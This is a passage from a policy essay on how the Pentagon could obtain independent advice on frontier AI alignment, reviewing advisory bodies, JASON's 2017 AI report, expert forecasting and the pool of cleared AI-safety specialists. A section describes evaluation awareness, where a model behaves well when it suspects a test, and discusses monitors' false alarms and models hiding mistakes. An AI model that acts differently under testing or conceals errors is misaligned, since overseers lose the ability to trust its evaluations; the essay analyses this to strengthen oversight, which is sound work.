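The STIB replaced the Defense Science Board, which had advised the Pentagon since 1956, and the Defense Innovation Board, which brought in methods from private technology companies. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, said the merger would create "one voice for innovation" in place of competing recommendations. A single recommendation is convenient for an official who wants to act quickly, but competing ones can be useful because they show the official that the question is still open.

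By May 2026 the STIB had 33 members. Its chair is Milan Nikolich, a former Pentagon research official. The members include two former DARPA directors, Steven Walker and Victoria Coleman, and Michael Anastasio, who directed both Livermore and Los Alamos. Others are the venture capitalist Shaun Maguire and Christopher Miller, who served briefly as acting defense secretary. The department lists 15 of the 33 with doctorates and eight with a retired military rank. The group has more experience running large programs than JASON does, but few if any of its members are known for research on AI alignment.

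The Department of War's *Charter Science, Technology, and Innovation Board* (2026) lets the secretary or deputy secretary appoint members for one to four years, subject to annual renewal. The board works on "specific, written tasks" from the secretary, the deputy or the under secretary for research and engineering. A federal official calls its meetings, approves the agendas and may end a meeting early. Subcommittees must report to the full board and may not brief the department directly. The board's estimated cost is $7,077,675 a year, about what JASON cost in 2019, though the board pays its members only their expenses.

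The STIB "does not advise on individual DoW procurements," so it could recommend how the Pentagon should test frontier AI models but not whether to buy a particular one.

The Science, Technology and Innovation Board (STIB) has no public task on alignment. In March 2026 its *Current Efforts* listed two studies that Congress had ordered, one on a missile test site at Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and the other on how the Pentagon should organize its software work. Two permanent subcommittees had broad assignments on strategy and innovation. One assignment mentions "emerging and disruptive technologies," which could include AI, but is mostly about adopting them.

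In the Department of Defense's *Terms of Reference* (2023), the under secretary gave a task force of the old Defense Science Board up to 12 months to study generative AI, which produces text and images. The questions covered new uses, reliability, security and how to prevent "unintended harm." A careful task force could have studied alignment under the last of these, but much of the assignment was about using AI more widely and fielding it faster. The board could store material at the highest levels of secrecy, but its members had no access to the department's networks, so they depended on what officials gave them.

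The under secretary for research and engineering also has a conflict of interest when the subject is AI. According to the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, this official chooses its study topics, and under its charter its advice goes to the secretary through the same office. Since August 2025, the Pentagon's AI office has also reported to the under secretary. A study that found the department's AI models unsafe would therefore reach the secretary through the official responsible for them. The under secretary would not necessarily suppress such a finding, but could avoid it by never requesting the study.

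The advisory committee law gives outsiders limited information about the STIB. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) listed the date, place and subject of a May meeting, and where to send written comments. The public could not attend because the under secretary had decided that the secret and unclassified material were too closely mixed to discuss separately. The department closed the July meeting too.

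### Federally funded research centers

FFRDCs can take on long analyses, war games and repeated testing, and they are far larger than any advisory panel. In July 2026 RAND's National Defense Research Institute won a Pentagon task order worth $452.5 million, according to *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Task Order for Defense Research & Analysis* (Jamison, 2026). That amount would have paid for JASON for about 65 years at its 2019 cost. The Pentagon committed no money when it signed, so RAND may receive less. The order falls under a contract that could reach $985.6 million, compared with up to $417 million for a five-year contract from 2021.

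Federal purchasing rules let an FFRDC see government plans and companies' confidential data that an ordinary contractor would not see. In return, the FFRDC must act in the public interest, avoid organizational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to its sponsor, and it may not compete with private companies for ordinary federal contracts. A company can therefore show an FFRDC its designs with less fear of helping a competitor. This would be an advantage in examining a frontier AI model, because developers guard their training methods closely.

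These rules address an FFRDC's ties to industry but do little about its dependence on the government. The Pentagon offices that pay for RAND's studies also choose the subjects, and the department reviews the arrangement before renewing it, usually every five years. A Jason who offends a sponsor loses a few weeks' pay, but an FFRDC analyst who does so may put colleagues' jobs at risk. That risk can affect how a report describes a failing program even if nobody threatens the analyst.

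A research center can criticize the agency that funds it. Congress ordered an independent assessment of the Pentagon's readiness for AI, and RAND carried it out. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf 2020) acknowledges funding from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the department's AI office, whose own work the study covered. RAND still concluded that methods for testing AI were nowhere near good enough to ensure that military systems would perform safely. Because Congress expected to see the study, an unwelcome finding would have been harder to suppress.

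### National Academies committees

The Academies are the most open. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that the advisory committee law covered one of their committees. Congress exempted them later that year, but set conditions. The Academies must publish the names and biographies of proposed committee members and let the public comment. They must disclose any unavoidable conflict of interest, and the agency that pays may not control the committee. They must also make the final report public, except for material that an agency could legally withhold.

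An outsider can therefore see who wrote the advice and what question they were answering, but can usually see neither with JASON. The National Academies' *Statement of Task*, for instance, sets out a study, requested by the Air Force, of how well the Air Force Test Center could test AI. The committee had to compare the Air Force's methods with industry's, consider how AI might become corrupted in operations or by cyberattack, and recommend promising research. Anyone who reads the statement can notice that it leaves out misalignment, which is a different problem from corruption because a model that nobody has attacked may still pursue the wrong aim.

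This openness slows the work and often limits access to classified material. The Academies took about three years to complete their study of crop estimates. Their committees can include people with clearances and can keep parts of a report secret, but a volunteer who lacks a clearance can't examine a model on a classified network. A sponsor can also badly limit a committee's access, as happened when the Havana syndrome panel's sponsor didn't share a secret report with it.

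### The Pentagon's own safety staff

Outside advisers accomplish little if nobody inside the department can carry out their recommendations, and the Pentagon has a small staff for this work. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, found that Responsible AI, the Pentagon's program for making AI safe and trustworthy, had trouble with both coordination and staffing. The department already counted 378 uses of AI at the time.

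The main coordinating group, the Responsible AI Working Council, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of the GAO report. Officials said they had been busy with other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO they had run into problems during the gap and that the council could have helped with them. The council had met since, but still had no charter saying who does what or how often it should meet.

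*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported that the office running the program had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. By April, 29 of the program's 64 planned tasks were incomplete. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools weren't available on its classified systems, and the Air Force complained that companies revealed too little about how their models worked.

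The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to charter the council and address the staff shortage. But the AI office has since become harder to follow from outside. After a presidential order in September told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November that the office's website named only two officials and that spokespeople would not say who was running Maven. An outside panel that found a dangerous flaw in Maven would need to know whom to report it to.

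### Britain's defence science committee

Britain failed to create its own JASON and relied on the Defence Science Advisory Council, an appointed committee of independent scientists. Peter Trier, one of its chairs in the 1980s, came from industrial research. Its last chair, David Delpy, was a former head of the public agency that funds engineering and physics research. The council was formally a public body separate from the Ministry of Defence, but it advised only the ministry.

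That changed in October 2016, when the government, after a review of such bodies, reclassified the council as an expert committee and replaced it with the Defence Science Expert Committee. A ministry can generally reshape or close an expert committee with less formality than a separate public body requires. The new committee may well give equally good advice, but its standing depends more on the ministry's goodwill. No minister had to dismiss anyone to make this change, so Parliament and the newspapers had little to object to.

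### Which form suits which question

A self-selected panel is the best choice for a narrow technical question when the facts are secret and the sponsor may dislike the answer. The rail gun and nuclear test studies both addressed such questions. JASON is a poor choice for year-round work and, because it avoids policy, for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

An appointed board is better for management questions, such as who should have the authority to take an AI model out of service. Former agency directors know why it is often unclear which office has that authority, and a secretary is more likely to listen to advisers he picked. But because he picked them, he shouldn't rely on them to tell him that his own AI strategy is failing.

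An FFRDC should test each new model within 30 days of its release, or the Pentagon's own staff could do so if it hires people for the work. A separate group should then check whether the tests can detect misalignment, because neither the center nor its sponsor has much incentive to find out that they can't. JASON could do this if the tests were secret. If researchers could publish the methods safely, the National Academies would be a better choice, because AI specialists around the world could then look for mistakes.

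GAO is the right body to check whether the Pentagon has followed the advice, and it doesn't need the department's permission to do so. But its reviews can be slow. The October report took about two years, long enough for the Pentagon to replace its AI models several times.

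## Whether generalist scientists can judge questions about AI alignment

Independent advisers with access to every secret they need can still misjudge a subject they don't know well. JASON studied AI in the summer of 2016 and published *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* in January 2017. Nearly ten years later, we can check what JASON got right.

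The sponsor, the assistant secretary of defense for research and engineering, wanted a "science base" for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning machines that could do any intellectual task a person can. The sponsor asked whether researchers had made the breakthroughs that a machine would need to gather and organize knowledge of any kind, and JASON answered "Generally speaking, no." The sponsor also asked whether researchers had made enough progress on reasoning and planning in unfamiliar situations. JASON replied that self-driving cars could cope with city streets, but that this had nothing to do with general intelligence. Finally, the sponsor asked whether scientists understood human social thinking well enough to build systems that earn a user's trust or that represent a user's goals and plans. JASON answered no on trust but saw "considerable potential" for representing goals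 and plans.

The fourth question came close to asking about alignment. The office cited a 2015 open letter in which leading AI researchers and other scientists warned of possible pitfalls, and asked whether anyone could ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do." JASON gave a two-sentence answer, still correct today, that methods for checking this were immature and that the Pentagon could help improve them.

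Seventeen people briefed the Jasons over three days in June and July. Nine were university researchers, seven were government officials, and one, Peter Norvig, worked at Google. The sponsor's office arranged the talks, which were all unclassified, and JASON heard nothing about the AI systems the Pentagon was developing. Seven talks had general or human-level intelligence in their titles, but none mentioned safety. Nobody came from OpenAI or Google's laboratory DeepMind, which were both openly trying to build AGI.

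### Why nobody can test every input

Most of the report is about deep neural networks, which are programs made of many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs (x) by numbers called *weights* (w), adds the results to a constant (b), puts the total through a simple function f, and passes the output, f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), to the next layer. In training, a computer repeatedly compares the network's final output with the right answer and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Engineers write the training code, but nobody chooses the weights, of which a large network has billions.

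JASON thought engineers could make a neural network's code as dependable as any other software, but it saw a problem with the weights. They depend on the training examples and even on the order in which the computer processes them, so two networks trained for the same job will have different weights and will probably give different outputs on unusual inputs. Nobody can work out what a network will do by reading its weights.

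Testing can't fill the gap either. A color picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, and if each can take 256 values, the number of possible pictures has more than seven million digits. JASON concluded that a network's response to all possible inputs is "unknowable."

JASON called deep learning weak on what engineers call the "ilities," such as reliability, verifiability and "attackability" (how easily an enemy can fool the system). The computer scientist Mary Shaw had described how a field grows from a craft into a commercial business and then into professional engineering, and JASON put AI early in the second stage. Companies could sell it but couldn't predict how it would fail. JASON urged the Pentagon to support a proper discipline of AI engineering and to test systems well outside the conditions it expected them to meet.

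This part of the report is still accurate. Researchers have since learned to interpret some of what happens inside a network, but they still can't predict its response to every input. This unpredictability is also a major part of the alignment problem, because a model with the wrong aim could pass every test that anyone has time to run. But the Jasons were thinking of mistakes, such as misread pictures, and did not consider that a system might behave differently *because* someone was testing it.

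### The panda and the gibbon

JASON's main example came from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by the Google researchers Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. A network labeled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence. The researchers then added a faint pattern that looks like random noise. To a person, the picture still looked like the same panda, but the network now labeled it "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence.

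To make the pattern, the researchers calculated whether raising or lowering each number in the picture would increase the network's error, and then moved it a tiny step (ε) in that direction. Each step is too small to see, but the steps add up. If a unit has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, the steps can change its total by ε × m × n. If ε is 0.007 and m is 0.01, the total changes by only 0.007 with 100 inputs, but by 210 with three million, which could easily outweigh everything else in the picture.

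The Jasons explained it differently, writing that in a space with so many dimensions there will always be "pockets" that the network misclassifies, and that the added pattern was the most direct route from panda to gibbon. Goodfellow and colleagues had already rejected the first idea in the paper that JASON cited, writing that "space is not full of pockets." The second idea is also wrong, because Goodfellow's method pushes a picture away from "panda" without aiming for any other label, and this picture happened to end up as "gibbon."

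If the errors lay in scattered pockets, an enemy would have to find the right one for each picture and each network. If they depend on the direction of the push, a pattern made with one network will often fool another. In a test on handwritten digits, patterns made with one network caused a second, differently trained network to misread 40.9 percent of them. An enemy might therefore prepare an attack without obtaining the Pentagon's model. Researchers have since argued about the cause of these errors, but attacks do carry over from one network to another.

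Several of JASON's diagrams came from Norvig's briefing, so the mistake may have started with a specialist. The Jasons were still right that the military probably couldn't tolerate such errors. But they got the mechanism wrong, and an official who hadn't read the original paper would not have noticed.

### What JASON got wrong about general intelligence

JASON wrote that claims that AI threatened humanity's existence seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. It named two signers of an open letter about AI, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk, even though its own tasking had mentioned leading AI researchers who signed. One of those researchers, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, had briefed the Jasons in July 2016. It is still unclear how great the danger is, but "uninformed" was a poor description even then, given who had signed.

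The Jasons saw a revolution in AI but "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI," and advised the Pentagon to spend only modestly on AGI. The sponsor did not want to hear this, since its tasking had included the statement that "we must develop the science base" for AGI. JASON was independent enough to disagree with its client, but its assessment of AGI was wrong.

The Jasons expected AI successes after AlphaGo to be as narrow as the earlier ones, and their argument was sensible. People had once thought that chess required humanlike strategy, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion mostly by searching through moves very fast. Newspapers then called Go the real test. In 2016 Google's AlphaGo beat a champion by combining neural networks with search and trial-and-error learning, but it could only play Go. The Jasons also assumed that general ability would have to come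 from the small field that called itself AGI research. It came instead from deep learning, after companies trained much larger networks on text on a very wide range of subjects.

JASON's report covered the main ideas behind today's frontier models. It describes training a network by feeding it sentences one word at a time and having it predict the next word. It suggests that this could help with translation or with answering questions about a sentence. Developers begin training today's frontier models in much the same way, on a vastly larger scale. The report also notes that networks got better as they grew, and that computing power limited their size.

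In 2016 a typical network trained for no more than two weeks on 8 to 16 graphics chips (GPUs). According to Stanford (2026), a review of emerging technologies, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 GPUs for about 100 days. That is 2.5 million GPU-days, compared with at most 224 for the 2016 network, or roughly 11,000 times as much before counting improvements in the chips. The Jasons, who had extended a growth trend too far in their climate study, had a growth trend here too but didn't ask where it led.

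The Jasons came closest when they discussed a street scene with a musician. No machine could predict whether a passerby was about to put money in the musician's tip bag, but JASON thought it "by no means impossible" that deep learning could do so with enough data. If the Jasons had followed that thought further, they might have doubted their conclusion.

Despite their skepticism elsewhere, they were too optimistic about self-driving cars. They thought policy was holding the cars back more than technology was, but the cars turned out to need years more engineering.

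In its account of the report, FAS emphasized that the difficulty of validating AI could keep the Pentagon from using it. ITPro focused instead on whether AI threatens humanity, and its headline, *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*, went further than JASON had.

### The 11 findings in 2026

JASON ended with 11 numbered findings. The table scores them against the position at the end of 2026.

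| JASON's finding | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI will be integral to most future military systems, so the Pentagon needs research and knowledgeable staff | All the combatant commands use Maven, and the Pentagon's AI safety program is short of staff | Right |
| 2. The line between AI and AGI keeps moving, but AGI is at most a small part of what matters to the Pentagon | The line moved, and general-purpose models became central | Half right |
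| 3. AI that assists people is important and closer than AGI | It came first, though general-purpose models now provide much of it | Right |
| 4. Deep networks beat typical people at many tasks, such as recognizing faces | They now do so at many more | Right |
| 5. Deep networks need large sets of labeled examples, except in special cases | Frontier models learn mainly from unlabeled text | Overtaken |
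| 6. Deep networks are winning, but large Bayes models (which build in prior knowledge) remain fruitful | Deep networks pulled far ahead | Half right |
| 7. Hybrids of networks and other methods show great promise | Models use search, memory and other software, but the network does most of the work | Half right |
| 8. Commercial GPUs are good for training, and special chips could run finished networks more efficiently | Developers use both | Right |
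| 9. Deep networks are immature in reliability, verification and resistance to attack | They still are | Right |
| 10. Increasingly, only large organizations can do cutting-edge research | Companies dominate the field | Right |
| 11. Most models need regular retraining, and purchasing must cope | The Pentagon now wants new models within 30 days of release | Right |

The tenth finding has held up best. Industry produced over 90 percent of notable frontier models in 2025, according to OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual AI survey. The ninth has held up too. The original survey, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), counts a record 362 reported AI incidents in 2025, though the rise is partly because more people use AI, so it is only weak evidence about reliability. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) also concludes that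 AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure them.

JASON's praise for Bayes models was reasonable. Its example was NET-VISA, a system for picking out secret nuclear tests from earthquake records, which Russell and his colleagues had built by describing in advance what natural tremors look like. JASON reported a prediction that it would cut the number of missed explosions by about 60 percent. Such models are still useful where data are scarce, but the main advances in AI came from other methods.

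JASON got seven of 11 findings right, but that count overstates its foresight. The fourth finding only described what networks could already do, and the third was a safe prediction. The second finding, which was wrong about how much general-purpose AI would matter, was the one the Pentagon most needed to get right. An official who followed all the others would have bought sensible hardware and worried about testing, but would have been badly unprepared for models that could do almost any office job.

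### Did specialists do better?

JASON's worst mistake, its view of AGI, was the mainstream view among experts. JASON quoted *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), in which a panel of 17 prominent researchers found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind." The panel thought nobody was likely to build machines with lasting goals of their own in the near future. Airhart, in a University of Texas news article, quotes the panel as expecting "specialized AI applications" to spread by 2030.

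Experts were still underestimating AI progress in late 2024. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that estimate, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

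Todd, a writer on AI, scored forecasts of AI progress made over the previous 18 months. The general public and "superforecasters," who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters are generalists, so this is some evidence against relying on general good judgment. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September.

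Shorter-term forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey answers with that year's results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Forecasters were also fairly close on most other tests, but 20 percentage points too low on one that measures hacking skill.

People who think about general AI full time have made the opposite error. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that AI was moving at about 65 percent of the predicted speed, an estimate they later raised to 75 percent. They were grading themselves, but Todd also rates their scenario as one of the most accurate. The knowledge that helped seems to have been narrower than expertise in AI research generally. A professor of computer vision,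 for example, may know no more than a physicist about how the largest language models will develop.

The panel that JASON quoted belongs to a Stanford project that reports every few years. According to Stanford HAI, the project's third report, published in November 2026, finds that AI has exceeded expectations. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, says it also finds that simply making models bigger is reaching its limits. The second finding may be right, but Todd says all the main drivers of progress have kept working so far, so a military adviser should be careful about relying on the panel again.

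Specialists therefore did somewhat better than generalists, but not by enough to make it safe to defer to them. A generalist panel might have helped by checking the experts' reasoning, as the Jasons did in 1979 when they built their own climate model. In 2016 the Jasons mostly explained other researchers' work clearly and adopted those researchers' opinion about the future.

### What a generalist can check

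Much of the evidence about a model's alignment comes from experiments and statistics, which most scientists understand. Suppose a developer reports that a model broke no rules in n separate tests. If the model breaks rules in a share p of cases, its chance of passing every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so a model that passes 1,000 tests could still fail 0.3 percent of the time. For a headquarters that generates 1,000 targets in a day, as Central Command reportedly did with Claude's help, that could mean three failures a day.

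A generalist would next ask whether the tests were independent of one another. If the developer had written 20 situations and reworded each one 50 times, the thousand tests might provide little more evidence than 20 independent tests would. The failure rate could then be as high as 14 percent.

Similar arithmetic applies to software that monitors a model for bad behavior. If a monitor catches 90 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, and one action in 10,000 is harmful, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. Officers who have to check every alarm will probably soon stop looking carefully. A developer could truthfully advertise the 90 percent detection rate without mentioning the false alarms.

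Generalists can also ask whether a test would catch a bad model. A physicist calibrates a detector with a known source before trusting it to find an unknown one. A developer could likewise deliberately train a model to misbehave, mix it with normal models, and give them all to the testers without saying which is which. If the testers can't find the bad model, their approval of the others is weak evidence that those models behave well.

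Generalist scientists can also check a developer's reasoning. A company might argue that its model is safe because it lacks the skill to do serious harm and would not try to do harm anyway. If the evidence for both claims comes from the same tests, they are not independent protections, because one flaw in those tests could undermine both.

Other questions need people who work closely with current models. These specialists have to judge whether testers got the best performance out of a model, since a clumsy prompt or a missing software tool can make a dangerous model look weak. They also have to judge whether training accidentally rewarded the model for hiding its mistakes, and whether its written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. They may know whether a safety result from the last model still holds for the next one, which may have been trained quite differently. A good scientist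 could learn all this, but it would take longer than a summer, and some of it would be out of date by the following summer.

### When a model may know it is under test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. A model can detect signs of a test, such as an unrealistic situation or an oddly convenient opportunity to misbehave, and its training may have taught it to act well when it sees them, much as an employee may work harder when the boss is watching. This makes its behavior in tests a weaker guide to its behavior in use.

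Frontier models sometimes write in their reasoning, before acting, that they suspect they are being tested. Testers can count how often this happens, but the count may miss cases where a model recognizes a test without mentioning it.

The effect on the earlier calculation could be severe. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests but recognizes 960 of them as tests, and always behaves well when it recognizes one. Only the other 40 are evidence of how it acts when it believes a situation is real. The failure rate in use could then be about 7 percent instead of 0.3 percent. This is a worst case, because a model that suspects a test may not change its behavior, and it might also mistake real work for a test and behave well there.

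A generalist can do this calculation and see why running another thousand tests of the same kind wouldn't help. But the result depends on how often the model recognizes a test and how its behavior changes when it does. Finding out takes specialist work, such as building tests from realistic records, or altering the model's internal activity to make it less likely to suspect a test and then checking whether it behaves worse. A panel without anyone who understands these methods would have to trust the developer's figure for the most important number in the calculation.

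### How far to trust a generalist panel

The best argument for generalists is that they can judge whether evidence supports a claim without having a stake in the answer. After three days of briefings during an AI boom, the Jasons told the Pentagon that nobody could fully verify the technology it was about to depend on. They were right, for a reason that didn't depend on the latest model. They also rejected some of what they had heard, listing several older approaches, such as systems built from hand-written rules, that were not about to advance rapidly. Many of the specialists who could correct the Jasons' technical errors work for the companies that sell the models, and the independent specialists made the Jasons' worst technical error too.

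The best argument against generalists is that when experts disagree, a newcomer can't easily tell who is right and tends to side with the majority. The Jasons heard from both Russell and more conventional researchers, then reported what "most computer scientists" thought. Their reputation gave that opinion extra authority without adding any evidence. In the stockpile reviews, weapons designers were full members of a study and could have told JASON when it misunderstood something. In 2016 the AI specialists gave talks, and JASON made clear that they were not responsible for the findings.

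On this record, militaries would do well to have a panel of generalists judge whether a set of tests supports a developer's claims. The panel shouldn't forecast what AI will be able to do, and it shouldn't certify a new model without help from people who know that model well.

JASON could also have made its forecast much less harmful by saying what evidence would count against it, such as a single network that did well at many unrelated tasks without separate training for each. OpenAI published results like that for its model GPT-3 in 2020, and the Pentagon would have known then to ask the question again.

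## How a cleared advisory body could recruit people who know frontier AI

A panel that reviews frontier models needs at least a few members who have worked closely with such models. Those members would also need security clearances, no financial stake in the panel's findings, several free weeks a year and a willingness to help the military. Many people meet one or two of these conditions, but very few meet them all.

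### Who has the knowledge

Roughly 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, at about 70 organizations. The true number is probably higher, because many university researchers study the same problems without calling their work AI safety. The figure also leaves out most of the engineers who train frontier models, some of whom know more than safety researchers about how training goes wrong.

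The supply of beginners is growing quickly. AI safety research fellowships expected to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. A fellowship of a few months can teach someone to run a good experiment, but it does little to prepare them to tell a general that a company's evidence is worthless.

JASON's usual requirement of tenure would rule out many of the best candidates. The median new American PhD in computing was 30.8 years old in 2024, according to *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, a table from NCSES, the federal science statistics agency. Tenure usually takes at least another six years. A researcher who finished a doctorate in 2020, the year GPT-3 was released, might only now be coming up for tenure.

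### Citizenship and clearances

The government normally gives clearances only to US citizens. Permanent residents don't qualify, and the limited access foreigners can sometimes get doesn't include top-secret material.

The citizenship requirement for clearances excludes most young AI researchers. In 2022, people who were not US citizens earned 59 percent of AI-related doctorates from American universities, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025). NCSES counted 2,595 computing doctorates in 2024, and 57.7 percent went to people on temporary visas. Citizens and permanent residents together earned 37.1 percent, or about 960, and the permanent residents couldn't get a clearance.

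More than half of the American AI workforce was born abroad, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research center. Naturalized citizens can hold clearances, though, and experienced researchers have had more time to become citizens. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, found that most top AI researchers of Chinese origin stay in the United States, so some will presumably qualify for a clearance eventually. They may still face a long investigation if they have close relatives in China.

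All of the first 11 researchers Meta named to its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were immigrants, and seven came from China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), reprinted from the New York Times. Some may be citizens by now, but a Pentagon panel could not count on clearing even half of them.

Citizens also have to wait. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) reports that in the last three months of 2025, a top-secret clearance for a contractor's employee took 227 days and a secret clearance 156, counting only the fastest 90 percent of cases. By September 2026 the government was reporting an average for all cases, which ClearanceJobs put at 243 days for top secret and 197 for secret. Because the method changed, the two sets of figures don't show whether the wait grew.

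If a clearance takes 243 days, a scientist who applied on October 1 would get one around June 1, just in time for a summer study. Someone who agreed in the spring to join would miss that study. The Pentagon might adopt several new AI models during the wait.

Recruiting people who already have clearances is much faster. The Defense Department takes about two days to accept someone it has previously vetted, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. About 80 percent of government workers start on a preliminary decision while their investigation continues, but this wouldn't usually give them access to the most restricted programs. A new panel should therefore look first at the weapons laboratories and at academics who have done secret work before. The wait for everyone else could get longer, because the backlog of investigations rose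 from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the spring quarter.

### Pay, and why shares are worse than consulting fees

JASON's reported rate of $1,200 a day is good pay for most people who work on AI. Foreign AI workers on H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled employees, earn an average of $150,000 a year, according to *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* by EIG, a Washington economic policy group. That is about $600 a day over 250 working days.

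In 2025, frontier companies commonly advertised salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 a year for experienced researchers, or $1,200 to $2,000 a day, not counting shares. JASON's daily rate is at the bottom of that range, so the fee alone would not deter many people.

The shares make a much bigger difference. Suppose a researcher earns $400,000 in salary and receives another $1 million a year in shares. Six weeks of unpaid leave would cost the researcher about $160,000, but JASON would pay only $36,000. Professors don't lose pay this way, because American universities usually pay them for nine months' work and leave the summer free.

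Shares also create a conflict of interest that is harder to manage than one from a physicist's consulting work. A physicist who advises a missile company gets a fee whether or not the missile works, can stop at any time, and can stay out of studies of that company's products. An AI researcher's shares rise and fall with the company's reputation. A researcher with $5 million in shares would gain or lose $50,000 if a report moved the company's value by 1 percent, which is more than JASON would pay for the whole summer.

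Former employees often keep their shares, so their conflict of interest continues after they leave the company. If the company is private, they may need its permission to sell. Staying out of studies of their own company doesn't remove the conflict either, because a shareholder in one AI company can profit from a harsh report on its rival. A finding that no existing test can detect misalignment could hurt every AI company.

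The weapons-laboratory veterans who joined JASON's 1995 nuclear testing study had loyalties and reputations to protect, but they could not own shares in nuclear weapons.

### Would they agree to help?

The best evidence on experts' willingness to do military work is old and limited. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* describes a 2019 survey of AI professionals at American companies. In it, 38 percent felt positive about working on Pentagon projects and 40 percent were neutral. Only 164 people answered, 1.4 percent of those contacted, so the 38 percent amounts to about 62 people. RAND surveyed software engineers in 2021 and got 1,178 answers, a response rate of 1.1 percent. Most were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, but 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised.

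Neither survey asked about checking whether military AI is safe. AI professionals would probably prefer that work to building weapons, since about 40 percent of those in the 2019 survey were more willing to help if a project had stronger commitments to safety and privacy, or a defensive purpose, according to CSET's summary. Their main reason for refusing was fear of causing harm, followed by a lack of control over matters such as publication. JASON could do little to reassure them about the second concern because its sponsors decide who reads its reports.

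Both surveys also predate ChatGPT, the use of Claude in the war with Iran, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so opinion may have shifted considerably in either direction.

Some researchers reject any such work. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), who work at the Montreal AI institute Mila, urge their colleagues to refuse military money and collaborations where they can. They argue that even basic research with military funding brings universities closer to the armed forces and so contributes to weapons. They also recommend Science for the People, the group that published the Columbia protesters' case against JASON in 1972. They would probably object to a safety panel too, because it could make AI weapons more acceptable. Whether they are right depends largely on whether the panel could stop a bad system or only recommend improvements.

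### The models are inside the companies

A researcher at a frontier company can use its models months before the public does, examine their internal workings and read the training records. A professor usually gets the finished product with the company's safeguards on. He or she can count bad answers, but can't easily tell what the model would do without the safeguards, or whether training rewarded it for hiding mistakes. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and critic of these companies, concedes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that their staff have "access to vastly more information and resources than the public does."

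Insiders' knowledge also goes out of date. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had worked there for three and a half years when he resigned in October 2026. By his own account in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026), that made him "among the longest-tenured employees at the company." At JASON, a member with 14 years' service was less experienced than most. A cleared panel could keep its members for decades, but their knowledge of frontier models might be out of date within a year or two unless they kept working with new ones.

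A panel recruiting former employees must therefore choose between people who left recently, who know more about the company's current models, and people who left longer ago, who have weaker ties to it.

### How many people are left?

A rough calculation shows how quickly the pool shrinks. It starts with the 600 safety researchers and applies each condition in turn.

| Condition | Share who meet it | People left | Basis for the share |
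|---|---|---|---|
| Works in the United States | Two-thirds | 400 | Guess |
| Is a citizen and can get a clearance | 40% | 160 | Figures for new PhDs, raised a little because some older researchers have become citizens |
| Has no job or shares at a frontier company | Half | 80 | Guess |
| Feels positive about Pentagon work | 38% | 30 | CSET's 2019 survey |
| Can spare six weeks and keep up with new models | Half | 15 | Guess |

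Including people who felt neutral in the survey would raise the final number to about 31. The result depends heavily on the guesses. About 46 people would qualify if every share were a quarter higher, and fewer than four if every share were a quarter lower. The conditions also overlap. For example, citizens may be more willing than foreigners to help the Pentagon, which would leave more people than the table suggests.

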